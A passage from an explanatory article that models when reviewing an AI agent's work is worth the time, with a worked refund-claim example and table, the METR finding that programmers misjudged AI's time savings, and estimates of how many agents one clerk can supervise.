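One Reddit user whom Mittal and colleagues quote had to check an agent so often that the job took several times longer than doing it alone. A leader can estimate when this will happen. Let S be the time that delegating a task saves before anyone checks it, and v the share of that time that a review takes. Let p be the chance of an error and q the share of errors that the review catches. Finally, let R be the cost of fixing an error that the review catches and C the cost of one that it misses, both in minutes. The gain from delegating a task and reviewing it is then

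S(1 − v) − p[qR + (1 − q)C].

Without a review, it is S − pC.

Suppose the refund agent saves a clerk 10 minutes per claim and a review takes 3 minutes, so v is 30%. The review catches 80% of errors, and each caught error takes 10 minutes to fix. Each missed error leads to lost money and angry phone calls equivalent to 200 minutes of work.

| Claims with an error | Gain per claim without review | Gain per claim with review |
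|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.0 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| 2% | 6.0 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| 5% | 0 | 4.6 minutes |
| 10% | −10.0 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| 15% | −20.0 minutes | −0.2 minutes |

If the error rate is below about 2%, the head loses more by reviewing every claim than she saves, but she should still check a random sample to make sure the rate stays low. Between 2% and about 15%, delegation is worthwhile with a review. At 5%, for example, it is worthwhile as long as the review takes less than 76% of the time saved. Above about 15%, the clerks should do the work themselves.

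A careless review can be worse than none. If the reviewer still spends 3 minutes on each claim but catches only 20% of errors, the department loses 1.1 minutes per claim at an error rate of 5%, compared with not reviewing at all.

A leader should measure the time AI saves, not just ask people about it. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI. Today's agents are much more capable than the early 2025 tools they used, so the slowdown probably no longer holds. But people can still misjudge how much of their day they spend checking and correcting AI's work.

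### How many AI agents can one person supervise?

Researchers in robotics have a simple formula for this. If a machine can work for a time NT before it needs attention (its *neglect time*), and each interaction takes a time IT, one person can handle at most

1 + NT/IT

machines. If a refund agent works for 30 minutes between questions and each question takes a clerk 5 minutes, she can handle seven agents.

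That assumes the agents take turns perfectly and the clerk never needs a break. In 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested people who redirected simulated missiles in flight. They managed 12 about as well as 8 but did worse with 16, and their performance suffered once they were busy more than about 70% of the time. To stay below that level, the clerk should have about five refund agents.

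No experiment seems to have established a comparable limit for AI agents that do office work, and the missile result doesn't apply to them because the missiles mostly flew themselves and each decision was short. An agent that works alone for longer produces more for someone to check. If each agent works for eight hours without asking a question, a clerk who needs 5 minutes per interaction could in theory handle 97 agents. But if she needs an hour to check each agent's work for the day, the limit is nine, or about six if she should be busy only 70% of the time.

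Better checking tools could raise that number. If software matches every payment with the bank's records and shows the clerk only the ones that differ, she might check one agent's work for the day in 20 minutes and supervise about 17 agents. She would still have to read the claims that no record can settle, such as the one involving the widow's coat.
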